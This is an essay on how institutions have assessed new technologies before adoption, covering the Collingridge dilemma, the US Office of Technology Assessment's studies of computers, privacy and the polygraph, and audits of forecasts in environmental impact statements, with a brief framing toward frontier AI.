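# How institutions have assessed new technologies before adopting them, and what the record implies for frontier AI

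## What assessing a technology before adoption involves

An ex-ante assessment is a formal study of a technology's likely consequences, done before the decision to adopt, fund, permit or sell it. Since about 1970, governments have required or paid for such studies of dams, reactors, laboratory experiments and medicines, among other things. The definition applies only when there is such a decision, and for the technologies with the widest effects there usually isn't one. Individual firms and households adopted electricity and the computer over decades, for their own reasons, and no legislature voted on whether to adopt either.

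Economists call electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they lead their users to invent more. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995) set out the definition that later writers use. Its main examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. The list in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also includes the factory system and chemical engineering, so a general-purpose technology need not be a machine.

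The electric motor shows how such a technology spreads. Around 1900, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing, and by 1930 more than 80 percent. Motors made power cheaper, and putting one on each machine also let owners rearrange the whole plant around the flow of work. In a steam-driven factory, shafts and belts carried power from a central engine, so machines had to stand where the shafts ran.

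That rearrangement makes a general-purpose technology hard to assess in advance. Its users do much of the inventing, so many of its consequences depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. A panel of experts studying the electric motor in 1900 could have looked into shocks, fires and the price of power. To foresee the new factory, it would have had to come up with the factory engineers' ideas itself. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg make the same point about electronics, suggesting that nobody would have thought of the carburetion of a car engine as computing. A technology's effects can be disputed even in hindsight. In 2000, decades into the computer's spread, the economist Robert Gordon argued that information technology did not measure up to electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the two eras and found them similar.

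Institutions have therefore assessed something smaller, usually something with an owner, an application or a budget. The Office of Technology Assessment studied policy questions for the US Congress. An environmental impact statement normally covers a project, though the one for the American breeder reactor covered a whole programme. Reviewers of recombinant DNA work assessed experiments, and drug regulators assess products. Ethics researchers funded by the Human Genome Project studied the implications of a research field. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at any given time, mostly test models one by one.

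A general-purpose technology spreads to most industries and prompts thousands of unconnected people to invent things. A single drug or dam does neither, so a good record of assessing them does not prove that anyone can foresee the effects of a general-purpose technology. These cases are still informative because a general-purpose technology reaches people through particular products and projects, and those are often the only points at which somebody has the authority to refuse. Failures in these cases are also better evidence about general-purpose technologies than successes are. If a regulator with years of trial evidence on one molecule still misses a harm, there is little reason to expect a committee to do better with a technology whose uses nobody has invented yet.

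### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gave the problem of timing its standard form, which Croy (1996) sets out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology, but they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. In its early years a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

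Collingridge's example was the car in 1908. Its design and use were still easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that would run out. Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, includes a House of Lords discussion of cars from July of that year, in which the speaker was concerned about dust. A Royal Commission had found that dust was undoubtedly a nuisance, spoiling Sunday afternoons for people in roadside cottages, and had suggested changes to the structure of the car, treatment of the roads and some regulation of speed. These were sensible responses to a real harm, but one that anyone standing by the road could already see.

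Collingridge argued that change becomes so slow because of entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first one until altering it means altering them too. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the warning signs he found in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Forecasts can increase entrenchment. Energy planners who fear a shortage predict generous growth in demand and build for it; consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Competition can also increase entrenchment, when rivals put all their effort into perfecting the same design and stop looking at alternatives.

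Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes in such decisions show up quickly and cheaply, do little damage, and cost little to undo. On this view, many small power stations are better than a few enormous ones, even at some loss of efficiency. Monitoring should also continue for as long as anyone can still argue about the technology.

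Croy objects that this advice requires the very foresight that Collingridge gave up on. Flexibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have put a price on monitoring it. Croy therefore treats prediction as a matter of degree: nobody in 1990 could forecast every effect of the electric car, but they could forecast far more than anyone could have about the petrol car in 1908. The objection looks right, but the electric car is an easy example because roads, drivers and eighty years of accident statistics already existed. Croy leaves open how well people can foresee the effects of a technology with no such predecessor, which is a question for the historical record.

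People had raised this worry before Collingridge's book. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) collects early definitions of technology assessment, which means advising a legislature or the public on a technology's likely benefits and harms. In 1967, Representative Emilio Daddario introduced a bill meant to catch undesirable side-effects "in advance of their crystallization". A 1971 Library of Congress report went further and required assessors to foresee catastrophic consequences before a technology "becomes entrenched". At a 1970 hearing, an academic critic told Daddario's subcommittee that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible", since nobody can trace all the effects even of past technologies, and that markets had guided technology well enough.

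Daddario's ambitions were more modest than the critic supposed. In a 1967 statement, he emphasised short-term effects that assessors could predict "with a useful degree of probability", and left slow changes in values and attitudes largely outside the task. That programme is workable and close to Croy's position. Its drawback is that the slow and indirect effects of a general-purpose technology may well be the large ones.

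### Four questions

Institutions as different as these can be compared by asking four questions about each: what triggers the assessment, who performs it, what it can stop, and who checks it afterwards. The European Environment Agency took a similar approach in *Twelve late lessons*, asking each case-history author four questions, beginning with when the first credible scientific warning came and what the responsible bodies then did about it. However, the agency started from known hazards, so every case involved a harm. Starting from the institution makes it possible to include assessments that worked and those that raised false alarms.

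A technology is assessed only if something triggers an assessment. A law may require one automatically, a company may trigger one by applying for permission, or a politician may ask for one. In 1975 Ronald May, chair of the American Bar Association's science and technology section, described a survey of technology assessments carried out for the National Science Foundation. According to the Congressional Research Service, only about one in ten of the assessments had begun because somebody had developed a new technology and wanted to know its impact. The rest had begun with a problem, which suggests that much early technology assessment started only after problems had appeared.

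Who performs an assessment largely determines which harms it considers. The National Academy of Public Administration complained in 1970 that federal agencies' assessments covered few direct consequences outside the agencies' own interests and treated indirect ones in purely technical and economic terms. Using independent assessors doesn't fully solve this, because a field may have only a few experts. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Lead exposure was one of the harms nobody foresaw in 1908, and when it was eventually studied, Kehoe's findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

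Assessors differ in their power to stop a technology. Some can keep a product off the market, some can only delay a project until the paperwork is in order, and some can only publish their findings. An assessor without a veto may still change what others decide, but those others can ignore its warning even when it is accurate.

If early foresight is as poor as Collingridge argued, much of the protection has to come from checking after adoption and catching mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Checking is also the only way to find out whether the assessors judged well. An institution that never compares its forecasts with events can repeat the same error for decades without anyone there noticing.

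### Telling a prevented harm from a false alarm

A detected harm is one that assessors identified before adoption and that later occurred or was prevented because of the warning. Detected harms are divided by whether people acted on the warning. A missed harm is one that occurred after adoption and that assessors had not identified. A false alarm is a harm that assessors predicted but that did not occur, for reasons other than the precautions taken.

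Ignored warnings are common enough to have their own literature. The fourteen case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 are largely about hazards for which there was clear evidence that nobody in authority took seriously. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, call these "false negatives", a term that could easily suggest harms nobody foresaw. The two problems need different remedies. Better science might have caught an unforeseen harm, but an ignored warning suggests that the people who gave it lacked power or that nobody was willing to listen.

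The hardest distinction to make is between a prevented harm and a false alarm. Suppose a country is about to license a new refrigerator coolant. A panel of engineers warns that the standard rubber seal will crack with age and let the coolant leak into kitchens, and it expects 200 poisonings a year. The regulator orders a thicker seal, which adds $4 to the cost of each refrigerator. Ten years later, people have bought ten million refrigerators, the thicker seals have cost $40 million, and hospitals have seen no poisonings. A newspaper columnist calls the warning a scare, but hospitals would also have seen no poisonings if the thicker seals had prevented them.

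The columnist could be right. If the old seal would never have cracked, the figures would still be $40 million and no victims. Hospital records can't show whether it would have cracked, because every refrigerator in the country has the thick seal. Researchers could find out by studying old seals, perhaps in a neighbouring country that never passed the rule, or by running one on a test bench until it fails. But once the danger seems to have gone, hardly anyone has a reason to pay for such tests.

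Managers know that preventing problems earns little credit. Repenning and Sterman (2001) titled their paper on the subject *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. *Superstitious Learning*, in The Systems Thinker, traces that line to an interviewee and describes companies that reward people who solve crises over those who prevent them. A body whose whole job is early warning has the same difficulty getting credit every time its budget is reviewed.

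Hansen and Tickner describe a real case that resembles the refrigerator story, involving nitrites in bacon. Nitrites cure meat and keep out the bacterium that causes botulism. In the late 1970s American officials had evidence that nitrites also react in the body to form carcinogens called nitrosamines. A ban would have risked more botulism, so in 1978 the Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound, such as a form of vitamin C, that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. Twenty years later two critics listed the case against nitrites among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Hansen and Tickner see the episode as smart management of a risk. Officials certainly acted on the warning, but it is only probable that this prevented harm, because the bacon tests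 show that exposure fell, not how many cancers would otherwise have followed.

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as regulatory overreaction. They counted a case as overreaction only if it involved actual regulation and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both criteria: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American corn. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

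This is a good reason to distrust published lists of scares, but it is weaker evidence for Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare. Their test excludes all unsettled cases, some of which may yet prove harmless. It also excludes alarms that led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, which frightened many parents and did damage. An assessment that issued such a warning would have raised a false alarm in the sense used here, whether or not a government acted on it.

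To be reasonably sure that a technology caused an outcome, assessors need to know what happened without it. The 1976 swine flu programme allowed such a comparison. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford committed $135 million to producing vaccine for the entire American population, but the programme ran into trouble and reached only about 40 million of 200 million people. No epidemic came, even among the 160 million who were not vaccinated, so the vaccine is unlikely to be the reason.

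## The Office of Technology Assessment and its reports on computers

Emilio Daddario's 1967 proposal became law in October 1972 as the Technology Assessment Act. The Act created the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress whose basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The speeches that the Congressional Research Service collects from the preceding decade are as much about the executive branch as about technology. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took expert advice from the same scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts.

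The office advised Congress, which kept close control over it. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, set the office's policies and appointed its director for up to six years. An assessment could start when a committee chair or the board asked for it, or when the director proposed it after consulting the board. Chairs could forward requests from the senior member of the minority party, and in practice the two usually asked together. The board could subpoena witnesses, and executive agencies had to supply information on request. But the office could not forbid, license or delay anything, and the Act barred it from running a laboratory.

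In an essay in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, Gregory Kunkle argues that this control made the office "more of an information agency" than an independent early-warning system. The criticism is serious because the office was charged with giving early indications, and committee chairs seldom ask about a technology until someone seeks funding for it or complains about it.

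A full assessment took one to two years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*. The staff assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticised drafts. The staff deliberately looked for panel members who would disagree, and nobody pushed them towards consensus. Contractors analysed data and wrote case studies. Outside experts then reviewed the draft, the director approved it, and the board decided whether to release it. The office alone was responsible for the conclusions.

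The office presented those conclusions as options. A typical report explained a problem, set out several things Congress could do about it, and gave the advantages and drawbacks of each without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, thought this suited its readers, since many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do. The format also protected an agency that had to serve both parties. But a list of options can't turn out to be wrong in the way that advice can, so the office's judgement was harder to check.

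Congress gave the office $2 million for 1974, its first year of funding, and $21.3 million for 1995, the year Congress voted to close it. Adjusted for inflation, the budget peaked in 1992. The law capped the permanent staff at 130 in 1978 and at 143 from 1985, but the office also used contractors and temporary researchers. Over two decades it produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

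### From request to publication

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981) was a broad study of computers in American society that began with a narrower request. In February 1976 the House Ways and Means Committee asked the office to examine a new computer system that the Internal Revenue Service wanted for tax administration. In September a second House body asked about the same system and added much wider questions about government data. By the end of 1978, other committees had asked about electronic mail, electronic banking and the criminal records held by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

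The office published a preliminary study of the tax system in March 1977 and a preliminary study of the FBI's records in December 1978. Its board had approved a larger assessment in March 1978, and work began that October. The office planned a single report with case studies of criminal records, the Postal Service's part in electronic mail, and electronic funds transfer.

The staff and the advisory panel dropped that plan after concluding that they could make some observations about information systems in general, but could fully assess only a particular system, with its own users and laws. They too settled for assessing something smaller than the general-purpose technology itself. The case studies became separate reports, and the general volume became an introduction to them. For a time the staff doubted whether it could tie them together at all.

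The panel had about thirty members, including Paul Baran, one of the inventors of packet switching, the technique used to send data across the internet; the privacy scholar Alan Westin; Sherry Turkle, who studied how people think about computers; a vice president of the postal workers' union; and the head of finance at the clothing chain Gap. The staff wrote working papers on technology, industry, social trends and law. A second panel checked the technology paper, and a group of unpaid lawyers checked the legal one by post.

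The report came out in September 1981, three years after work began and more than five and a half years after the first request. IBM had launched its Personal Computer the month before.

### What the staff expected of computers

The 1981 report forecast that small computers would become common in homes and businesses during the 1980s, and that most computers would be connected to a network at least part of the time by the end of the decade. The forecast was right about the direction of change but too early. Census Bureau surveys found a computer in only 15 percent of American households in 1989, and home network connections became common in the late 1990s.

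The staff were so cautious about jobs that they predicted little. They said it was uncertain whether computers would raise or lower total employment, but expected some workers to lose their jobs and be unable or unwilling to retrain. They thought sales clerks, bank tellers and secretaries were among the occupations at risk. They also expected electronic mail to eliminate postal jobs, though probably no faster than workers would leave anyway. Postal employment rose until 1999 and then fell, largely through attrition.

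A member of the panel observed that firms find it easier to replace workers with machines by not hiring than by firing, so companies coming out of a slump might automate instead of rehiring. This roughly describes the "jobless recoveries" after the recessions of 1990 and 2001, although nobody has shown that automation was their main cause.

The staff were much bolder about privacy. People in earlier debates had assumed that individuals handed over personal information knowingly, in exchange for some benefit. The staff expected computers to collect more and more of it without people's knowledge. A shop's till would record what a customer bought, when and where, and the shop might sell the record. Campaigners were already compiling mailing lists that held people's religious beliefs, income and donations, and using them to predict who would support a candidate. The staff thought such a list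 resembled a political dossier. They also saw that cheap storage would remove the main reason for throwing old records away.

All of this happened, on a scale far beyond mailing lists, though some of it was happening already. The warning about campaign lists, like the House of Lords' concern about dust in 1908, described a harm that people could already see. The staff's contribution was to recognise that the harm would grow as storage and networks became cheaper.

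OTA looked further ahead in its warnings about automated decisions. It wrote that a system processing benefit claims or student loans in bulk might have "subtle biases" in its code that made it approve claims that looked normal and reject unusual ones. Employers, lenders and insurers might also judge people on statistical predictions instead of anything they had done. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. This counts as a detected harm, but Michigan built the system anyway, so the warning went unheeded.

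The staff expected individual components to become more secure but whole systems to become harder to protect, because a break-in anywhere on a network could compromise all of it. They had an early example in a newspaper story about schoolchildren who had allegedly used a small computer to get into the data banks of several Canadian companies. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, copied itself from machine to machine and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet.

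They also worried about dependence on the new systems, which would fail less often than the old ones but could do far more damage when they did. A failure might also spread to connected systems "domino-like". They urged Congress to consider how society could keep the option of giving up a system that turned out badly and avoid becoming "locked in". David Collingridge had recommended something close to this a year earlier. Congress had no obvious way to follow the advice, because most of these systems belonged to private companies with their own reasons for buying them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

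Some of the expectations failed. The staff thought computers would probably help restore growth in American productivity, but that benefit came late, as growth stayed disappointing until the mid-1990s. The pocket lie detector is a better candidate for a false alarm. Companies were already selling small devices that they said could detect lying from stress in the voice. The staff expected wristwatch-sized versions within a few years, which people could use on others in secret, but such use never became a common problem.

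The staff acknowledged that they had not analysed four important subjects in great detail: computer crime, the flow of data across borders, legal protection for software, and the "information gap" between people who could use the new services and people who could not. They also listed possible long-term effects on culture, politics and people's view of themselves, but did not try to assess them. They wrote that society had not yet learned how to predict what would follow from changing so many factors at once.

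The OTA's definition of its subject was probably a greater limitation. The office defined a "national information system" as one that a government or private organisation had set up to handle information about people or institutions, and it treated networked personal computers as a secondary concern. The study therefore concentrated on the FBI and the banks and gave little attention to ordinary users. Yet many of the harms that people now associate with computers, such as online harassment and viral rumours, come from what users publish to one another. These are the harms the study most likely missed, and they arose from uses that barely existed in 1981.

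### The warning about a national database

The Office of Technology Assessment later examined one of these worries. Its 1986 report *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* warned that computerised files, electronic searches and networks were rapidly creating "a de facto national database" of personal information on most Americans.

In 1965 the Social Science Research Council had proposed a National Data Center to bring together statistics from all federal agencies. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings over the next three years and remained unconvinced that the centre could keep its records confidential or stick to its original purpose. When the staff wrote "de facto" in 1986, they meant that linking separate files could produce much the same thing without a vote.

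Congress had also passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people see and correct federal records about themselves and generally forbids an agency to reuse those records for a new purpose without their consent. The Act made a large exception for "routine use", meaning any use compatible with the original purpose. Neither Congress nor the Office of Management and Budget, which supervised the Act, had explained which uses were compatible, so agencies could fit many kinds of exchanges of records under the exception.

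The staff worried about three techniques. Computer matching compares two whole files to find people who appear in both, such as federal employees who have defaulted on student loans. Front-end verification checks an applicant's statements against other databases before an agency grants a benefit. Profiling searches records for people who resemble a type that interests investigators. In 1974 officials could in principle have done all of this by hand, but there were too many records for it to be practical. The Act therefore relied on individuals to notice when an agency misused their files, which they had little chance of doing by 1986.

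No federal body was collecting figures on any of this, so the Office of Technology Assessment ran its own survey. Agencies reported 539 record systems covered by the Privacy Act, containing 3.5 billion records. Fifty-seven percent of the systems with records on more than 500,000 people were fully computerised. The agencies that replied had gone from a few thousand small computers in 1980 to about 100,000 in 1985, but only about 8 percent of agencies had revised their privacy guidelines to account for them. Three of 37 agencies had weighed costs against benefits before running a match. Sixty-seven of the 100 agency units that answered a question about staffing had at most one person working on the Privacy Act.

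The totals were certainly too low, because the staff had asked each agency about only its ten largest systems, and the Internal Revenue Service, the Army and the Navy had not replied. The survey is good evidence that the files were huge and that hardly anyone was supervising them. The claim that they were becoming one database also depended on how freely agencies exchanged records. For this, the staff cited laws of 1982 and 1984 that had authorised exchanges with little discussion of privacy, and the social security number, which was becoming a de facto national identifier.

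The report offered Congress four options: do nothing, regulate particular practices, strengthen or create a supervisory body, or study information policy as a whole. The staff came about as close to a recommendation as the office's rules allowed by adding that doing nothing would in effect endorse the database.

Congress chose to regulate one practice, the matching of records, through the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Agencies that wanted to match records for benefit programmes or federal payrolls had to sign a written agreement giving the purpose, legal authority and expected savings, and an internal "data integrity board" had to approve it. Before cutting off anyone's benefits because of a match, the agency normally had to check the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it. These rules addressed several faults the survey had found, although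 members of Congress had worried about matching before the survey.

The 1988 Act regulated each match separately and set no limit on their combined effect. It exempted some matches for tax administration and criminal investigation, and Congress did not create an independent data protection board. Congress also continued to create links between records. A 1996 welfare law set up a national register of newly hired workers, mainly to trace parents who owed child support.

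In March 2025 President Trump made consolidation a policy. In an executive order on "eliminating information silos", he told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, as far as the law allowed, and to let agencies share and consolidate records. In April the Treasury agreed to let immigration officials request taxpayers' addresses. That year, the Department of Homeland Security also connected its system for checking citizenship to Social Security records, so that officials could look people up in bulk by Social Security number. States began using the system to check their voter lists.

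The government's case was mostly about waste. Agencies pay people who are dead, ineligible or already paid, often because the information that would stop the payment is in another agency's computer. The Government Accountability Office estimated improper payments at about $162 billion for 2024. Officials also argued that staff could not modernise old systems without seeing what was in them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by the president, to use Social Security records while a lawsuit over its access continued.

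The district judge in that case had called the team's work a "fishing expedition" for fraud that it merely suspected. Critics also objected that the government was using information people had provided for one purpose, such as paying tax, for another, such as deportation, which the Privacy Act was meant to prevent. They added that combined files are a richer target for thieves, and that immigrants who fear the tax office may stop filing returns. A federal judge ruled against sharing taxpayers' addresses in November 2025, and litigation continued into 2026. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements in the Social Security case and acknowledged that members of the team had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved.

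The 1986 warning therefore counts as a detected harm on which Congress partly acted. The staff correctly identified the mechanism, including the role of the social security number. They were weaker on timing, because they used the word "rapidly" for something that took almost forty years to become official policy, and they gave no date by which the warning could be judged. The four outcomes also fit this case imperfectly, because people disagree about how much of what happened is a harm. A supporter of the 2025 order would say that the staff correctly forecast a benefit.

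### The polygraph

An earlier request was far narrower. The House Committee on Government Operations asked the office to review the scientific evidence for polygraph tests, which record breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In March 1983 President Reagan had issued a directive that allowed agencies investigating leaks of classified information to require employees to take the tests, and the Defense Department was planning to screen more of its staff.

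*Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, published that November, reviewed existing studies. The staff found no single figure for the polygraph's accuracy, because the results varied so much with the examiner, the person tested and the questions. In ten field studies of criminal investigations, examiners on average correctly identified about 86 percent of guilty people and wrongly classed about 19 percent of innocent people as deceptive. That error rate ranged from zero to 75 percent across the studies. There was very little research on screening employees when no particular offence was under investigation, and it did not establish that the test worked.

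Arithmetic shows why screening is harder than investigating a crime. Suppose ten of an agency's 10,000 employees leak secrets, and the averages from the criminal cases apply. The test would catch about nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 1,900 innocent people. Investigators could not tell from the test which of the people flagged were leakers.

The review had a modest effect on federal practice. Congress had temporarily halted the Pentagon's expansion before the review appeared. The administration suspended the polygraph part of its directive early in 1984, but it was also under attack over a plan to censor former officials' writings, so the suspension can't be credited to the review alone. Congress later authorised a limited screening programme at the Pentagon. The clearer legal result was the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, whose supporters cited the review. The Act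 barred most private employers from using the test to screen staff but exempted the government, the employer the review was about.

Later evidence supported the staff. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In 2003 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on for security screening. Once the harm had been detected, Congress largely prevented it for private employees, but the government mostly accepted it for federal employees.

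The staff who reviewed the polygraph had an easier task than those who studied computers. The polygraph had existed for decades, studies of it were already available, and whether it worked did not depend on future inventions. The timing also helped, because Congress had the answer while the government was still deciding how far to expand its use.

### What a fair test would need

These three publications are a poor sample of the roughly 750 that the office produced, because their subjects are still in the news and warnings that came true are easier to remember than those that did not. The rest could have a high rate of false alarms.

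After twenty years, the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed its own work in *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Five staff members assessed 18 full reports, two from each of the office's nine programmes, and asked former and current congressional staff for their views. Most of those consulted thought the office was the best, or nearly the best, at analysing technology policy. They rated its objectivity highly, apart from some lapses, but were less happy with how long the reports took to appear and to read. Programme managers had chosen the 18 reports, so the sample may have been better than the office's usual work.

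The reviewers asked whether the reports were useful to Congress. When four former congressional staff listed what they wanted from a report, they agreed most strongly on readability, objectivity and timeliness. Accuracy appeared in a longer list below these. The reviewers' statistical profile of the 18 reports covers these qualities, along with the methods and the treatment of policy options, but has no heading for whether predictions came true. The 1972 Act did not require the office to compare old forecasts with events. The duties it listed ranged from identifying impacts to pointing out where Congress needed more research.

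To test the predictions properly, researchers would have to choose reports at random, list every prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, and have people who did not write the reports compare each prediction with what happened. This would be slow, because many of the predictions have no date or probability attached, and the reviewers found that eight of their 18 reports lacked an index.

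## Environmental impact statements for projects

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Approving or funding a project counts as an action, so the Act covers private pipelines and solar farms as well as the government's own dams. These statements are mandatory, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment studied a technology when a committee, its board or its director wanted it to.

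Congress gave the requirement little thought. Under the original bill, agencies had to provide only environmental "findings", and nobody brought up court review of the statements in the debates, according to Bennon and Wilson's *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023). Other governments still copied the idea. More than 190 countries now have some form of impact assessment law, according to Retief, Bond and colleagues' *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)* (2026). American legislators have since proposed similar assessments for algorithms.

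### From proposal to lawsuit

From 1978 to 2025, one set of government-wide rules set the procedure for reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which Ruple and Race (2020) describe in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*. A group of counties in Utah, for example, wanted about 88 miles of new track to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The line needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator. Because that approval was a federal action, the Act applied.

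An agency first screens the project to decide how much study it needs. Routine actions, such as minor repairs, fall under a "categorical exclusion" and need almost none. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a short environmental assessment, and it can stop there if it finds no significant impact. Only projects with significant effects need a full environmental impact statement, as a new railway through mountains clearly did. The Government Accountability Office has estimated that exclusions make up 95 percent of the documents, assessments nearly 5 percent and full statements less than 1 percent.

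The next step is scoping, in which the agency announces that it will write a statement and asks the public which issues it should cover. The Board did this in June 2019. The agency then drafts the statement, comparing the proposed project with other ways of reaching the same goal and with doing nothing. The Board compared three routes, published its draft in October 2020, held public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. The agency must consider the comments and respond to them in a final statement. The Board published its final statement, which was more than 3,600 pages long, in August 2021 and approved the railway four months later.

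The agency that decides on a project is also responsible for its impact statement, although consultants often write much of it and the project's sponsor often pays them. The Environmental Protection Agency comments on other agencies' statements but can't veto a project.

Opponents can then sue. A court asks whether the agency followed the required steps and took a "hard look" at the likely effects. If the agency did not, the judge can send the statement back for more work and may halt the project in the meantime. Eagle County, Colorado, which lies on the oil trains' proposed route, and several environmental groups sued over the Utah railway. Their case reached the Supreme Court.

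The Act requires agencies to consider environmental harm but doesn't require them to avoid it, so a court can't order an agency to choose the least harmful option. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled on a proposed ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. It wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, provided the agency had followed the required procedure. An impact statement can therefore accurately predict severe harm and have no effect on the decision. The Act's supporters expect it to work indirectly, because officials who must publish a project's harms, and the alternatives to it, will find the worst choices hard to defend.

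### Checking the forecasts

That theory assumes the published forecasts are worth reading. In a study published in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), Paul Culhane compared forecasts with what happened. His team drew 150 American statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 whose projects had gone ahead, mostly early enough to provide several years of data. The projects involved harbours, highways, housing, public lands and nuclear plants.

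The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. The team chose 239 forecasts to check, covering physical, biological, economic and social effects. It used existing records and interviewed people who knew the projects. It found usable figures for only about half of the 239, and judged the rest from documents, interviews or simple facts, such as whether an agency had done something it promised.

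The team rated 65 outcomes, or 27 percent, as close to the forecast. Another four were complicated but basically as forecast, which brings the share to just under 30 percent. Almost as many, 64, matched the forecast only because it was vague. For example, federal housing officials wrote that schools in St. Paul, Minnesota, had enough capacity for the children from a new apartment complex. Enrolment at the local school had fallen by about half, so the forecast would have held whether the complex added no children or several hundred.

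Only 15 outcomes plainly contradicted the forecast. One concerned a housing estate near a firing range in Virginia. Officials had written that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting, but in April 1983 poor shooting by some military police sent dozens of stray bullets into houses and gardens. The remaining 91 fell in between, often because an effect was larger or smaller than the agency had forecast.

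Culhane's interviewees identified only three impacts that the statements had not anticipated, and only one of them was harmful. Dredging in Tacoma Harbour, Washington, had stirred up toxic sediment. The statements covered five more impacts so briefly that Culhane did not count them as properly anticipated. These findings are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that agencies miss few harms, because interviewees can report only what somebody has noticed, and the team was looking within about a decade of most of the projects. The Tacoma case came to light only because later studies showed that the sediment was toxic.

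A British audit also had trouble with vague forecasts and missing data. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects that had received planning permission. They could check 488 of the predictions by visiting sites, interviewing people and reading documents. They judged 383 of these accurate or nearly so, and 105 inaccurate.

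The British team found that 79 percent of the predictions it could check were correct, but these made up only 44 percent of all 865 predictions. Another 12 percent were shown to be wrong, and the remaining 44 percent could not be checked. The true overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 44 percent, if all the unchecked predictions were wrong, to 88 percent, if they were all correct. Like Culhane, the team found few unpredicted impacts, with six across the 28 projects.

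Agencies also forecast a project's benefits, which matter just as much when officials decide whether a harm is worth accepting. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines that authorities in British Columbia had approved in endangered caribou habitat. The mines produced 59 percent of the forecast employment and 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax. Both errors favoured approval, though three mines are too few to say much about assessments in general.

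Economic forecasts were also the least accurate kind in Culhane's study, though not by much. The Army Corps of Engineers had justified deepening a channel near Boston by saying that larger tankers would use it. Between 30 and 50 deep-draught ships came in each year before the work, but only 15 to 25 did afterwards, because the power station that received most of the deep tankers had closed. The Corps may have been right about the channel, but the benefit depended on a power station it did not control.

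The Act does not require agencies to compare their forecasts with what happened. Culhane found that agencies often lacked adequate information about the consequences of their own projects, so they could not learn from their mistakes. Nearly forty years later, Retief and colleagues list poor follow-up among the weaknesses of impact assessment worldwide.

### Cost, delay and lawsuits

For 1,161 statements finished between 2010 and 2017, the median time from the first notice to the decision was 3.6 years and the mean was 4.5, according to White House figures that Ruple and Race cite. A quarter took more than six years. The median was 2.9 years at the Forest Service and 6.9 at the Federal Highway Administration. The Act does not account for all of this time, and the figures don't separate work on the statement from time lost because a sponsor changed its plans, money ran out or another law required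 a survey.

Most agencies don't track what their statements cost. The Department of Energy does, and its statements averaged $5.8 million between 2003 and 2012, though a few very expensive ones raised the average.

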